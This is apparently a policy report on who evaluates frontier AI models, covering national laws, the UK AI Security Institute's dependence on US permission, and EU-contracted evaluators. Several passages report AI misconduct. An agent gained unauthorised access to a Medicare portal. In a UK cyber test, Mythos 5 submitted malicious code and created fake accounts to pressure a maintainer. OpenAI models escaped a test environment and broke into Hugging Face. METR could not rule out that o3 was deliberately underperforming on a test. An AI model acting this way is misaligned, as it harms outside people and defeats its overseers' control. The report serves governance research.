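South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) translates the title of Article 30 as "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness", and the Korean title also uses the ordinary word for support, *jiwon*. *Korea's New AI Law*, an analysis by the Brussels think tank ECIPE, explains that providers of high-impact AI should "endeavour to obtain inspection and certification in advance". Korean users should give priority to certified systems but may use others. (ECIPE places the clause on providers in Article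 31, which in the official version deals with transparency.) The duty on providers is hard to breach, because a company that sought a certificate and failed to get one would probably have met it.

The clause also has little to do with frontier models as such. The *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), translated into English by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines high-impact AI by where people use it, including in energy supply, medical devices, hiring and the assessment of school pupils. A model that could help someone attack a bank's computers would not be high-impact for that reason alone, but a simple program that ranks job applicants might be.

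The inconsistency probably comes from the coding. Schwab and colleagues recorded a document's legal status separately from the strength of its language. Article 30 is part of a statute, so a count by legal status includes it even though it doesn't require any developer to undergo a test. Korean was also one of four languages that nobody on the team read well. The researchers used AI translation and checked it by translating the text back, but even when a phrase like "endeavour to" is translated correctly, the coding can miss how much it weakens a requirement.

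South Korea does impose safety duties on the developers of the largest models. Article 32 is titled "Obligation to ensure AI safety", and the law firm DLA Piper's guide, *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, lists duties for operators whose systems exceed a set amount of training computation. Schwab and colleagues classify the Korean duties to manage and assess risk as risk assessment, not evaluation. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's, and a model must also be state of the art and meet a severity test. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore fall outside the Korean class, but EU regulators would presume that it carried systemic risk.

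The Korean duty may well lead to more tests, because a developer can hardly assess a model's risks without testing it. But the developer carries out the assessment, so the duty creates no compulsory work for outsiders. The Act also covers foreign companies if their AI activities affect the Korean market or Korean users, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. It took effect on 22 January 2026, but the Ministry of Science and ICT promised a grace period of at least a year before fines.

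### Other ways to get models tested

Schwab and colleagues sort the jurisdictions into four groups. Those in the first bind developers by law, and the EU is the only member if South Korea does not qualify. In another group the state is the evaluator, in another methods are published but no one is required to use them, and the last relies on borrowed authority.

Japan, like Canada and the United Kingdom, belongs to the second family, in which the government builds the capacity to test and developers take part by agreement. Japan also uses its power as a customer. Under a June 2026 guideline, companies that sell generative AI to the government must complete check sheets on testing and conformity. The guideline calls for verification before release and again after a major update, but creates no legal duty. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to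 mean "obey", though a developer that sells nothing to the Japanese state can still ignore it.

Singapore publishes testing methods and leaves others to apply them. Its AI Verify toolkit lists specific technical attacks to try, and a 2026 starter kit covers applications built on large language models. The government has proposed a baseline set of safety tests and, eventually, an accreditation system. Its only firm commitment, made in a 2023 strategy, is to test frontier models itself. Free methods could help evaluators in Jakarta or Nairobi start work. They spread what Adan and colleagues call design authority, but not infrastructure authority, because a toolkit doesn't give anyone access to an unreleased model.

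In the United Arab Emirates, existing regulators of banks and other firms have extended their powers to AI. In a 2026 guidance note, the central bank calls for qualified outsiders to review the cybersecurity of banks' AI suppliers every year. The note is formally guidance, but a bank that ignores it risks losing its licence. In the Dubai International Financial Centre, a business zone with its own laws, the data protection commissioner accredits bodies that certify autonomous systems. Schwab and colleagues consider this the most explicit third-party certification scheme in their sample.

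These powers create work for outsiders, but of a limited kind. If a Dubai bank uses a customer service program that runs on a frontier model, an annual security review might find that intruders could steal customers' data from the supplier. But the reviewer would have no particular reason to check whether the model deceives its users or could help somebody plan an attack.

The families overlap. Japan has power over suppliers because it buys from them, and Schwab and colleagues give a purchaser's power over its suppliers as an example of borrowed authority. The classification works better as a list of methods that one government can combine than as a way to sort countries.

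### AI institutes without enforcement powers

Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a public body whose job includes evaluating AI, but only the EU's AI Office has enforcement powers. The other ten bodies are the institutes of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. If one of these institutes found that a model helped users to write malicious software, it could tell the developer, inform ministers or publish the result, but it could not order the developer to fix the model or delay its release.

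This arrangement has some advantages. Companies might share less with an institute that could punish them, and a body that only measures has less reason to exaggerate or play down a result. A separate regulator could act on its findings. Nearly half of the 144 public bodies that Schwab and colleagues recorded have enforcement powers, including many financial supervisors and ministries.

But those powers mostly apply to banks, online platforms and other firms that the regulators already supervised, and seldom to the company that built the model. Of the 31 bodies created specifically for AI, only four have enforcement powers: the EU's AI Office, two in the Emirates, and a Kenyan commissioner's office that has only been proposed in a bill. Schwab and colleagues argue that governments could fix this by changing the institutes' mandates, without waiting for an international agreement. However,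 a new mandate would not give a small country much leverage over a developer in California.

### Bills and plans that would require more

Several governments have considered going further.

| Jurisdiction | Proposal | What it would add | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026 | Duties on developers; accredited AI auditors | In committee on 30 July 2026 |
| Nigeria | National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill, 2025 | Duties on developers; accredited AI auditors | In committee on 30 July 2026 |
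| Brazil | Bill 2338 of 2023 | Duties on developers | In committee on 30 July 2026, after more than three years |
| Chile | AI bill of 2024 | Four evaluation duties on developers and users of AI | In committee on 30 July 2026; the government in office since March has not supported it |
| Australia | Australian AI Standards | Independent evaluation of frontier models | Announced on 10 November 2026 |

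The Kenyan and Nigerian bills would each have a regulator accredit AI auditors, an idea Schwab and colleagues trace to financial and standards regulation. Accreditation would give the two governments some of the legal authority over evaluators that they now lack. Kenya's bill would also create a commissioner with enforcement powers, so an auditor's findings could have consequences. Nigeria's bill would require a minister to publish a yearly report on compliance and AI's effects in different sectors.

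Neither scheme would necessarily produce Kenyan or Nigerian evaluators of frontier models. Unless the rules required local ownership or staff, a regulator could accredit METR or the Nairobi office of an international consultancy. Accredited auditors would also need access to the models, and a developer that did not want to give it might withhold a new model from Kenya, whose market is far smaller than the EU's. The bills seem more likely to create work for auditors who examine systems used by local banks, hospitals and government offices.

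Australia's plan is aimed at frontier developers. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government portal for Medicare statistics. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese responded in November with a plan for a new AI safety regulator and, as The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports, independent checks of frontier models. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* lists third-party evaluation alongside risk assessments, incident reports and security controls during development and use. The planned legislation is called the Australian AI Standards, according to Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting*.

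None of this is law yet. On the day of the announcement, EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reported that the government had set no date for introducing the legislation. Eleven days later, Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, gave the date as early 2027 and noted that the civil penalties were still unspecified. The word "Mandated" in that title is therefore premature.

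If Parliament passes the plan, Australia will move from borrowed authority to binding duties on developers. The effect on the pool of evaluators will depend on whose reports the new regulator accepts. If it accepts evaluations that METR or Apollo Research has already done for the developer, Australia will rely on the same few organisations as other jurisdictions. If it insists on evaluators it chooses itself, they will need training and access to developers' models.

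### Whether evaluators are needed before the duties

So far, most of the legal demand for outside evaluators concerns systems already in use. Rules requiring independent checks appear mainly in financial supervision and data protection, and slightly more provisions apply to organisations that deploy AI (43) than to those that provide it (40). This work suits local firms but seldom requires a frontier evaluator's skills. Brundage and colleagues suggested that evaluators outside the United States and the United Kingdom might be scarce even where political support exists, and legal demand for them also appears to be scarce under these rules.

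New South Wales is an exception. State agencies there must use an assessment framework that covers whether an AI system can be shut down without resistance and whether it shows deception, collusion or self-preservation. METR and Apollo Research specialise in questions like these. An agency buying an AI assistant would struggle to answer them without expert help.

Half of the jurisdictions in the sample have no binding rule on general-purpose AI. One could argue that they don't yet need evaluators, because nobody would have to hire them or give them access, and scarce specialists could do more good at METR or the UK AI Security Institute. Anton Leicht, a policy writer whom Schwab and colleagues discuss, argues that countries without frontier developers have little hope of constraining them and should concentrate on how people use AI. On that view, these countries would need auditors of banks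 and hospitals more than frontier evaluators.

However, organizations can need an evaluator even where no binding law requires one. Banks in Dubai and government suppliers in Tokyo face pressure to have AI systems checked because of documents that are formally only guidance. Governments also need technical advice to write good laws. Many provisions name a test but set no pass mark, which suggests that their drafters lacked such advice or could not agree on what should count as a pass.

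Another reason to start early is that a government may have little time to recruit and train a team. Australia went from the Medicare incident to a plan for compulsory evaluation in five months. A government that waits for a law before developing any expertise will probably have to hire American or British evaluators when the law takes effect, and may then find it easier to keep using them.

Many governments already build evaluation capacity before requiring tests. Twenty-three of the evaluation provisions create institutes, toolkits or similar arrangements without requiring anyone to be tested, and Canada's national research council has advertised for staff to evaluate frontier models. This does not prove that the order is right, because creating an institute is politically easier for a government than imposing a duty on a powerful foreign company, and the institute can become a substitute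 for the duty.

The objection is strongest against building a full frontier evaluator in every country. Without a legal right of access, even a skilled team in Nairobi would mostly have to test public models through an API. A smaller group could still write tests in Kiswahili, question a foreign evaluator's report and advise the parliamentary committee considering the Kenyan bill. It would cost much less than a second METR, and it could do this work whether or not the bill became law.

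## The UK AI Security Institute and its dependence on American developers

The United Kingdom built a large evaluation body, the AI Security Institute, without first requiring developers to let it test their models. The institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and developers have taken part voluntarily. In September 2026 a reported request from the White House interrupted that arrangement, although the institute had lost none of its money, staff or computers.

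### Ample resources and no right of access

By its own account, the AI Security Institute receives £66 million a year, employs more than 100 technical staff and has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces a further £120 million, nearly two years' funding at the current rate. The yearly increase depends on how many years the money covers.

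The institute's researchers study whether models can help with cyberattacks, how well safeguards hold up, whether models behave as intended, and how people could control them if they did not. They also test whether a model can conduct AI research, copy itself or manipulate people. Their work also covers chemistry and biology, according to the government announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which reports that every system tested had safeguards that could be bypassed.

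Early access lets a developer fix such weaknesses before the public can exploit them. Marta Granados Hernández, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that the institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that would have allowed users to develop biological weapons, and that all were fixed before release. Her description probably overstates the danger, since someone who bypasses a safeguard gets only the model's help, and building a weapon takes much more.

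The institute cannot insist on early access to models because it has no legal power to make companies share them, and only legislation could give it that power (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In the terms Adan and colleagues use, it has design authority and most infrastructure authority, but no guaranteed access to the models.

### The American institute and its government's power

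The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Department of Commerce and also relies on agreements with developers. In May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Its partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024 and continue on renegotiated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

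The American centre appears to be smaller than the British institute, which Bloomberg describes as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. But the centre belongs to a government that can restrict what American companies export, and most frontier developers are American.

The US government has added other kinds of review since the May agreements. In June President Trump signed an executive order promising a "voluntary process" for developers to share models with the government 30 days before a broader release. The order ruled out making this a licensing regime. Later that month, however, OpenAI executives said that no such process existed yet, according to the press article *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. The government also began a classified benchmarking process in June, according to CEPA.

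In August, Trump administration officials met technology leaders to finalise a security review of AI models before their release. The review covers only closed models, which developers keep under tight control, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). These are the same models that the British institute needs a developer's permission to test, since anyone can download and test an open model once it is out.

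### Which foreign governments could test the strongest models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive, and the company withdrew its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Gold explains in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that officials feared the models' hacking abilities. About two weeks later the White House asked OpenAI, which agreed, to restrict GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Sam Altman told employees in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases.

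By August the US government's role had grown. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the government now had to approve the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, the companies' programmes for sharing restricted models. The White House called participation voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

| Model | Reported access outside the United States in 2026 |
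|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The AI Security Institute was the only non-American body able to judge its safety |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic withdrew both in June; the AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI at first limited it to a few partners that the US government had approved |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic limited it to American organisations at launch, without a British test beforehand |

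Britain is the only foreign government in these accounts with early access for safety testing. CEPA's claim that Britain was alone in having access to Mythos Preview applies only to safety testing. Another foreign agency could still have used the model for a different purpose, such as finding flaws in its own computer systems. Within a week of getting access, the institute published a warning that Mythos could hack into critical infrastructure that had previously been secure. Governments without their own access could at least read that warning, unlike a classified American assessment.

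The institute's access was sometimes generous. It had a version of Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models. The institute discovered problems in those tests in July, after the June withdrawal. Either the US government had let the institute keep or regain access, or the tests took place before the directive. An exemption would show that American officials could treat an allied tester differently from other foreigners when they wanted to.

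### The September dispute

On 9 September, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release tests of one of its models for the first time. Anthropic announced that only a set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and that it was working with the US government to expand access to other partners in the US and abroad.

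On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Prime Minister Andy Burnham met Trump at the United Nations the same day. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them.

The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, according to a Politico report cited in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. The official justified this by saying "Because they're American companies" and described the practice as existing policy for every new frontier model.

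The British government said little in public. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, privately lobbied for a reversal. On 11 October The Telegraph reported that he had succeeded and that the institute could again receive unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

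The evidence for these events varies in strength:

- **Mythos 5.1.** Anthropic's own announcement and de Zoete's acknowledgement establish that the institute did not have the model.
- **The request.** Politico relied on unnamed sources, but an unnamed American official defended the policy and a British official confirmed the report. The White House did not reply to Politico or Bloomberg.
- **OpenAI's response.** OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. It is not established that the company withheld a model it would otherwise have shared.
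- **The reversal.** Later articles all rely on The Telegraph. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

It is also unclear whether the request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. Butcher writes that it did, but Kelly's report appeared 15 days before Politico's. Officials may have made the request privately earlier, or Anthropic may have decided on its own to hold the model back after its experience in June. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) says that Anthropic also declined to submit Opus 5.5, its second such refusal in a month, but neither company had confirmed this when the article appeared.

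Accounts differ on whether the White House "asked" or "ordered" the companies. The difference matters legally, because a company may refuse a request, but it probably mattered less in practice. Anthropic had withdrawn two models three months earlier because of a formal directive from the same government, and had reason to expect another if it refused.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between Politico's report and The Telegraph's. Counted from the first report about Mythos 5.1, it lasted at least 32 days. Either period is longer than the one to two weeks the institute allows for a first round of automated tests, so a delay this long can use up all the time available before a release.

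The restored access still depends on permission, and the reports mention no treaty or law that would stop the White House from making the same request again.

### Whether the two countries form one pool

Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, told CEPA that its partnership with the American government was "very robust" because Britain belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance that also includes Australia, Canada and New Zealand. The institute still lost access in September, though the alliance may help explain why it regained access so quickly. A country with weaker ties to Washington might wait longer for access or never get it.

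Even counting the United States and Britain as one bloc makes Britain look too much like an equal partner. The US government interrupted Britain's access, and the British government has no similar power over OpenAI or Anthropic. Its best source of leverage is Google DeepMind, which is based in London but has an American parent company.

The concentration index counts each of OpenAI's four embedded assessors by the country of its headquarters. If it instead counted them by the government with the most power over access to the model, Apollo Research would also count as American and the index would rise from 0.625 to 1. The September request reportedly concerned only the state institute. But Bloomberg described the earlier restriction on Anthropic as a ban on releasing its latest models to any foreign national, and a ban that broad could also affect British staff at a private evaluator.

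The UK institute still provides a separate opinion, since it chooses its own tests, publishes many of its findings and answers to British ministers. A Kenyan official could compare its report on Mythos with an American one and learn from any disagreement. However, both countries' evaluations depend on access that the US government can stop.

### The security case for few testers

The White House's stated reason is more about who tests first than how many test. If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, a government has good reason to want its own systems fixed before anyone else can use the model. Britain has the same reason to want the systems in its hospitals and power stations fixed, and each day it waits for access leaves it less time to prepare before release. Testing at the same time would serve both countries better, unless American officials fear that the British institute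 would leak.

The added risk of theft from a larger pool depends on how well each evaluator guards its copy of a model. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder of a copy has an independent 2 percent chance of having it stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft that year is 1 − 0.98², or about 4 percent, with two holders and 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22 percent, with twelve. The real probabilities are unknown, and the weakest new evaluator might have a far higher chance of theft than 2 percent, so the argument from theft risk is strongest against giving copies to small teams.

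Geoffrey Irving, formerly the institute's chief scientist, told The Guardian that AI companies lack the security to stop "an adversarial country from stealing the models". If he is right, denying evaluators access to the models gives limited protection, because a foreign spy service could steal them from the developer instead. Evaluators who receive copies should still guard them well, even if the developer's own security is weak.

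Testers can also cause harm without leaking anything. In the incident it identified in July, the British institute had given Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge on a simulated network, with the cyber safeguards off and a real internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) calls this serious but reports no real-world harm.

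The UK AI Security Institute's failure to contain a model it was testing is the best evidence for keeping the pool of evaluators small. The institute is well funded and has years of practice, so less experienced teams might do worse. However, limiting such tests to developers would not have prevented accidents either, because OpenAI's own models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The institute no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests, and it has strengthened its isolation and monitoring of models. Developers could require the same precautions of every evaluator before supplying a model without safeguards.

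Supervised access addresses much of the concern about theft. An evaluator can work on the developer's premises, using the developer's computers, and take away only agreed results. With remote access through an API, the developer can disable a stolen password, but it cannot recall a stolen copy of the model. In the calculation above, adding ten evaluators who work this way would not change the number of copies. These evaluators could still leak what they learned, including attack methods that work.

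State testers have a particular problem when developers can monitor their tests. CEPA notes that national institutes are useful partly because they have security information that developers lack. A British official may be unwilling to run a test based on secret intelligence if Anthropic's staff can monitor the computer. The developer could also learn the test and, deliberately or not, train later models to pass it. A locked-down computer controlled jointly by the developer and the institute might solve this, but it would take time to build and both sides would have to trust it.

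Working on site does not remove the problem of export rules either. If an order covers every foreign national, as Bloomberg described the one on Anthropic, it excludes a British tester in San Francisco as well as one in London. Only the American government can solve that, for example by granting a standing licence to evaluators that meet a published security standard. This licence would address Washington's stated concern better than case-by-case requests, and other countries' institutes could apply for it.

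### Proposals for a less dependent institute

Two sets of proposals from November 2026 would extend the institute's work beyond testing unreleased models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to support Britain's private evaluation firms. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use its free testing software, Inspect, which could become the standard tool. The institute would also help set requirements for firms that check AI in critical infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service, the national body that recognises competent testers, would certify the firms that met those requirements.

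This would reduce the institute's dependence on early access, because a firm checking software in a British power station needs the version in use and the operator's records. The government would also have some leverage as a customer, much as Japan does, and could make testing a condition of its contracts. But the work is closer to auditing systems than to evaluating frontier models. It would not replace work like the institute's evaluation of GPT-5, which found weaknesses in time for OpenAI to fix them.

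Cavanaugh and Camilleri also propose that the institute work with ARIA, Britain's agency for high-risk research, to develop ways to verify claims about AI and to identify and trace the actions of AI agents. They see the institute as a possible honest broker because neither AI superpower created it. The events of September weaken that case somewhat, since China might doubt the independence of a body that depends on the US government for access to models. However, research on verification does not require unreleased models, and other governments could check the methods themselves.

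On 30 November Burnham announced he was opening the institute's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries. It will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, according to *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and he wants members to agree that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. He also offered companies the institute's help with independent evaluation.

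The offer could help a small institute in Nairobi or Santiago write better tests and question a developer's claims. That institute might still be unable to see British results on an unreleased model, because evaluators usually work under confidential contracts and Washington might object. Good tests also go out of date. If the UK institute lost early access for a year, its staff would know less about the newest models and have less to teach others.

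The Treasury's October plan illustrates how hard it is to reduce this dependence with money. The Treasury promises to cut reliance on other countries and gives £100 million to a new AI biosecurity laboratory, but OpenAI and Anthropic are to support the same laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The institute can spend its extra £120 million on staff and computers, but it cannot use the money to oblige a developer to hand over a model.

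A British law could do so, for instance by requiring tests before a company sells a frontier model in the United Kingdom. In the announcement, Burnham asks companies to be transparent but proposes no such duty, and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill promoted there mainly concerns the defences of essential services. Developers would also face conflicting demands if the US government forbade them to share a model that British law required them to submit. They could comply with both by not selling the model in Britain, so the duty's strength would depend on how much they wanted British customers.

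## The European Union's binding rules and contracted evaluators

Unlike the British institute, the European Union has the legal right to examine frontier models. Its AI Act binds every developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including American developers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office. But the EU has few evaluators of its own, so the Commission has hired contractors, several of them American or British.

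### From a developer's own tests to a recall

The strictest rules apply to models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across society. The EU presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations falls in this group.

| Rule | Who acts | What they do | Role of outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 55 | Developer | Tests the model, including by attacking it; reduces systemic risks; reports serious incidents; secures the model | None required |
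| Code of Practice, Appendix 3.5 | Developers that signed the Code | Have independent evaluators test the model as well | Required, with two exceptions |
| Article 91 | AI Office | Requests documents and information | None |
| Article 92 | AI Office | Evaluates the model itself | The AI Office may appoint independent experts |
| Article 93 | AI Office | Requests compliance, safeguards, or the model's restriction, withdrawal or recall | None |

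A developer can comply with Article 55 using only its own staff, because the Act's preamble accepts internal testing. The obligation to involve outsiders comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers sign to show compliance more easily. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must satisfy the AI Office by other means.

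Appendix 3.5 allows a signatory to skip external evaluation if the model is at least as safe as another model that has already been fully assessed, or if the signatory searched early and could not appoint a qualified evaluator. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. A signatory that could not appoint an evaluator must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

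The scarcity of evaluators therefore weakens the rule. If several developers planned releases for the same month, one of them could truthfully report that every qualified evaluator was busy. Stricter qualification standards would make that more likely, while looser ones would let a developer satisfy the rule with a weak evaluator. Only a larger supply of good evaluators would avoid both problems.

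The Code also gives newer evaluators a way to get access to models. After release, signatories must offer an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must also publish their criteria for choosing among applicants. A team in Warsaw could apply without first winning a contract, although the developer would still decide whom to accept.

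Developers must send any external evaluation reports to the AI Office, so the Office sees evaluations it did not commission. If it doubts a developer's account, it can evaluate the model itself. Article 92 lets it request access through an API or by further means, including source code. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that API access alone is not enough to detect some systemic risks. It cites an early test of OpenAI's o3 in which METR could not rule out that the model was deliberately underperforming. The AI Office can request the deeper access needed to check for this, but it also needs people who know how to use that access.

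The Commission can fine a developer that ignores the rules on systemic risk up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. So far it has used milder measures. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. In an open letter, three civil society groups urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, because its most demanding rules rely on what companies declare about themselves.

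The Act generally does not cover a model's development before it reaches the market, and a company could keep a model out of the EU altogether, as Anthropic did when it limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations at launch. For such models, the EU has to negotiate. In its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the European Commission complains that "non-transparent, foreign-led processes" often determine who can use the most advanced models. Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) describes the plan as mostly recommendations.

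Negotiation has had some success. TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that the agency, ENISA, had both models to test by September. The agency received them within days of each other, one after months of talks.

### What the Commission is buying

The AI Office has some technical capacity of its own. It was one of three members of the international network of AI institutes that ran the network's 2025 tests of AI agents' hacking ability, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). It put much of the specialist work out to tender, in six lots, or separate contracts. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the tender's value at €9.08 million when the Commission announced it in spring 2025.

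| Lot | Planned budget | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1.8 million | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons |
| 2 | €2 million | Cyberattacks |
| 3 | €1.8 million | Loss of control over AI |
| 4 | €1.2 million | Harmful manipulation of people |
| 5 | €1.2 million | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination and threats to free speech |
| 6 | €1.08 million | Software for testing AI agents |

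The estimate rose slightly before bidding closed, to €9.33 million in the July contract notice, according to a copy on a Romanian site (licitatia.ro, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). The first five subjects closely match the systemic risks that the Commission listed when enforcement began (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, describes similar work for each of the five risk lots. Contractors hold workshops with AI Office staff to identify how a model could cause harm and what level of ability should cause concern. They then write new tests that are "private to the Commission", adapt public tests to the same framework, and draw up a standard procedure and reporting template. They also brief the Commission on new models and incidents, and carry out more complex evaluations on request.

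In the weapons lot, for example, workshop participants might describe a graduate student trying to grow a dangerous virus and list the steps where the student would probably get stuck. The contractors could write laboratory questions about those steps, have human virologists answer them for comparison, and set a score above which the AI Office would investigate further. The AI Office might then order a human uplift study.

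Lot 6 covers the software, cloud infrastructure and methods for testing models acting as agents. In Adan and colleagues' terms, the first five lots mainly give the Commission design authority, and Lot 6 gives it some infrastructure authority.

The €9.08 million budget is small for work on six subjects. Over three years, it comes to about €3 million a year, or roughly 4 percent of the UK AI Security Institute's £66 million. That would pay for 20 specialists if each cost €150,000 a year. The AI Office also has its own staff and computers, which this budget does not cover.

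### Who won the contracts

FAR.AI, the Californian nonprofit that has tested safeguards for OpenAI, leads the weapons lot. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), names two other consortium members and three subcontractors. SecureBio's share includes ready-made and new biological tests, studies of how human experts score, and software to make the tests easier to repeat. According to SecureBio (2026), this is its second large government contract for such tests, after one from the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

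Technopolis Group, a policy consultancy, leads the work on sociotechnical risks, which runs until the end of 2028. It had already helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice. Besides tests, it and its partners will produce a technical compliance toolkit and regular reports on emerging risks.

| Organisation | Lot and role | Headquarters | In the EU? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | Weapons, leader | San Francisco Bay Area, US | No |
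| SecureBio | Weapons, member | Cambridge, Massachusetts, US | No |
| SaferAI | Weapons, member | Paris, France | Yes |
| GovAI | Weapons, subcontractor | United Kingdom | No |
| Nemesys Insights | Weapons, subcontractor | United States | No |
| Equistamp | Weapons, subcontractor | United States | No |
| Technopolis Group | Sociotechnical, leader | Founded in Brighton, UK; offices in several EU countries | Depends on the office |
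| TNO | Sociotechnical, collaborator | The Hague, Netherlands | Yes |
| Algorithm Audit | Sociotechnical, collaborator | Netherlands | Yes |
| Wik-Consult | Sociotechnical, collaborator | Bad Honnef, Germany | Yes |
| Spark | Sociotechnical, collaborator | Not given in Technopolis's announcement | Unclear |
| Leiden University academics | Sociotechnical, experts | Leiden, Netherlands | Yes |
| University of Oxford academics | Sociotechnical, experts | Oxford, UK | No |

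Britain also appears to buy some of its expertise abroad. A notice on Find a Tender, the British government's procurement site, for a review of the UK AI Security Institute's risk assessment methods lists a Paris address for SaferAI.

One of the six organisations in the weapons group is in the EU (17 percent), or one in three without the subcontractors. For all six, the concentration index by country is (4/6)² + (1/6)² + (1/6)² = 0.5, almost the same as the 0.52 for the ten frontier evaluators that developers have named.

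Four of the seven participants in the sociotechnical group are certainly in the EU. Counting Technopolis and Spark would make it six, so the EU share is between 57 and 86 percent. Across both groups, the EU share is between 5 and 7 of 13 participants, or 38 to 54 percent.

The share of the money may be lower because the weapons lot has the larger budget. If the members of each group split its planned budget equally, those in the EU would receive between 33 and 44 percent of the €3 million for the two lots. But leaders usually receive more than subcontractors, and how the contracts divide the money is not public.

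These two lots make up a third of the planned spending, so the overall share could be quite different once the winners of the other four are included. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on one of those four, testing for harmful manipulation.

The contrast between the two groups suggests that Europe has many people who study discrimination and the social effects of technology, but far fewer who test frontier models for weapons risks. Yet TNO, a Dutch research organisation in the sociotechnical group, also has a laboratory for defence against chemical weapons. Europe has scientists who understand these weapons, but few of them have experience drawing out a model's abilities.

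### Qualifications and access still to be settled

In July 2026 the AI Office proposed a way to score external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented the system at an online workshop for experts from 19 organisations. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, evaluators should know the risk they are testing for and how to test for it. They should also be free of the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence.

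Workshop participants generally liked the proposal, but they raised concerns and suggested changes, including changes to how the system would score financial and managerial independence. The workshop did not produce final rules, and the AI Office describes its written responses as current views that may change.

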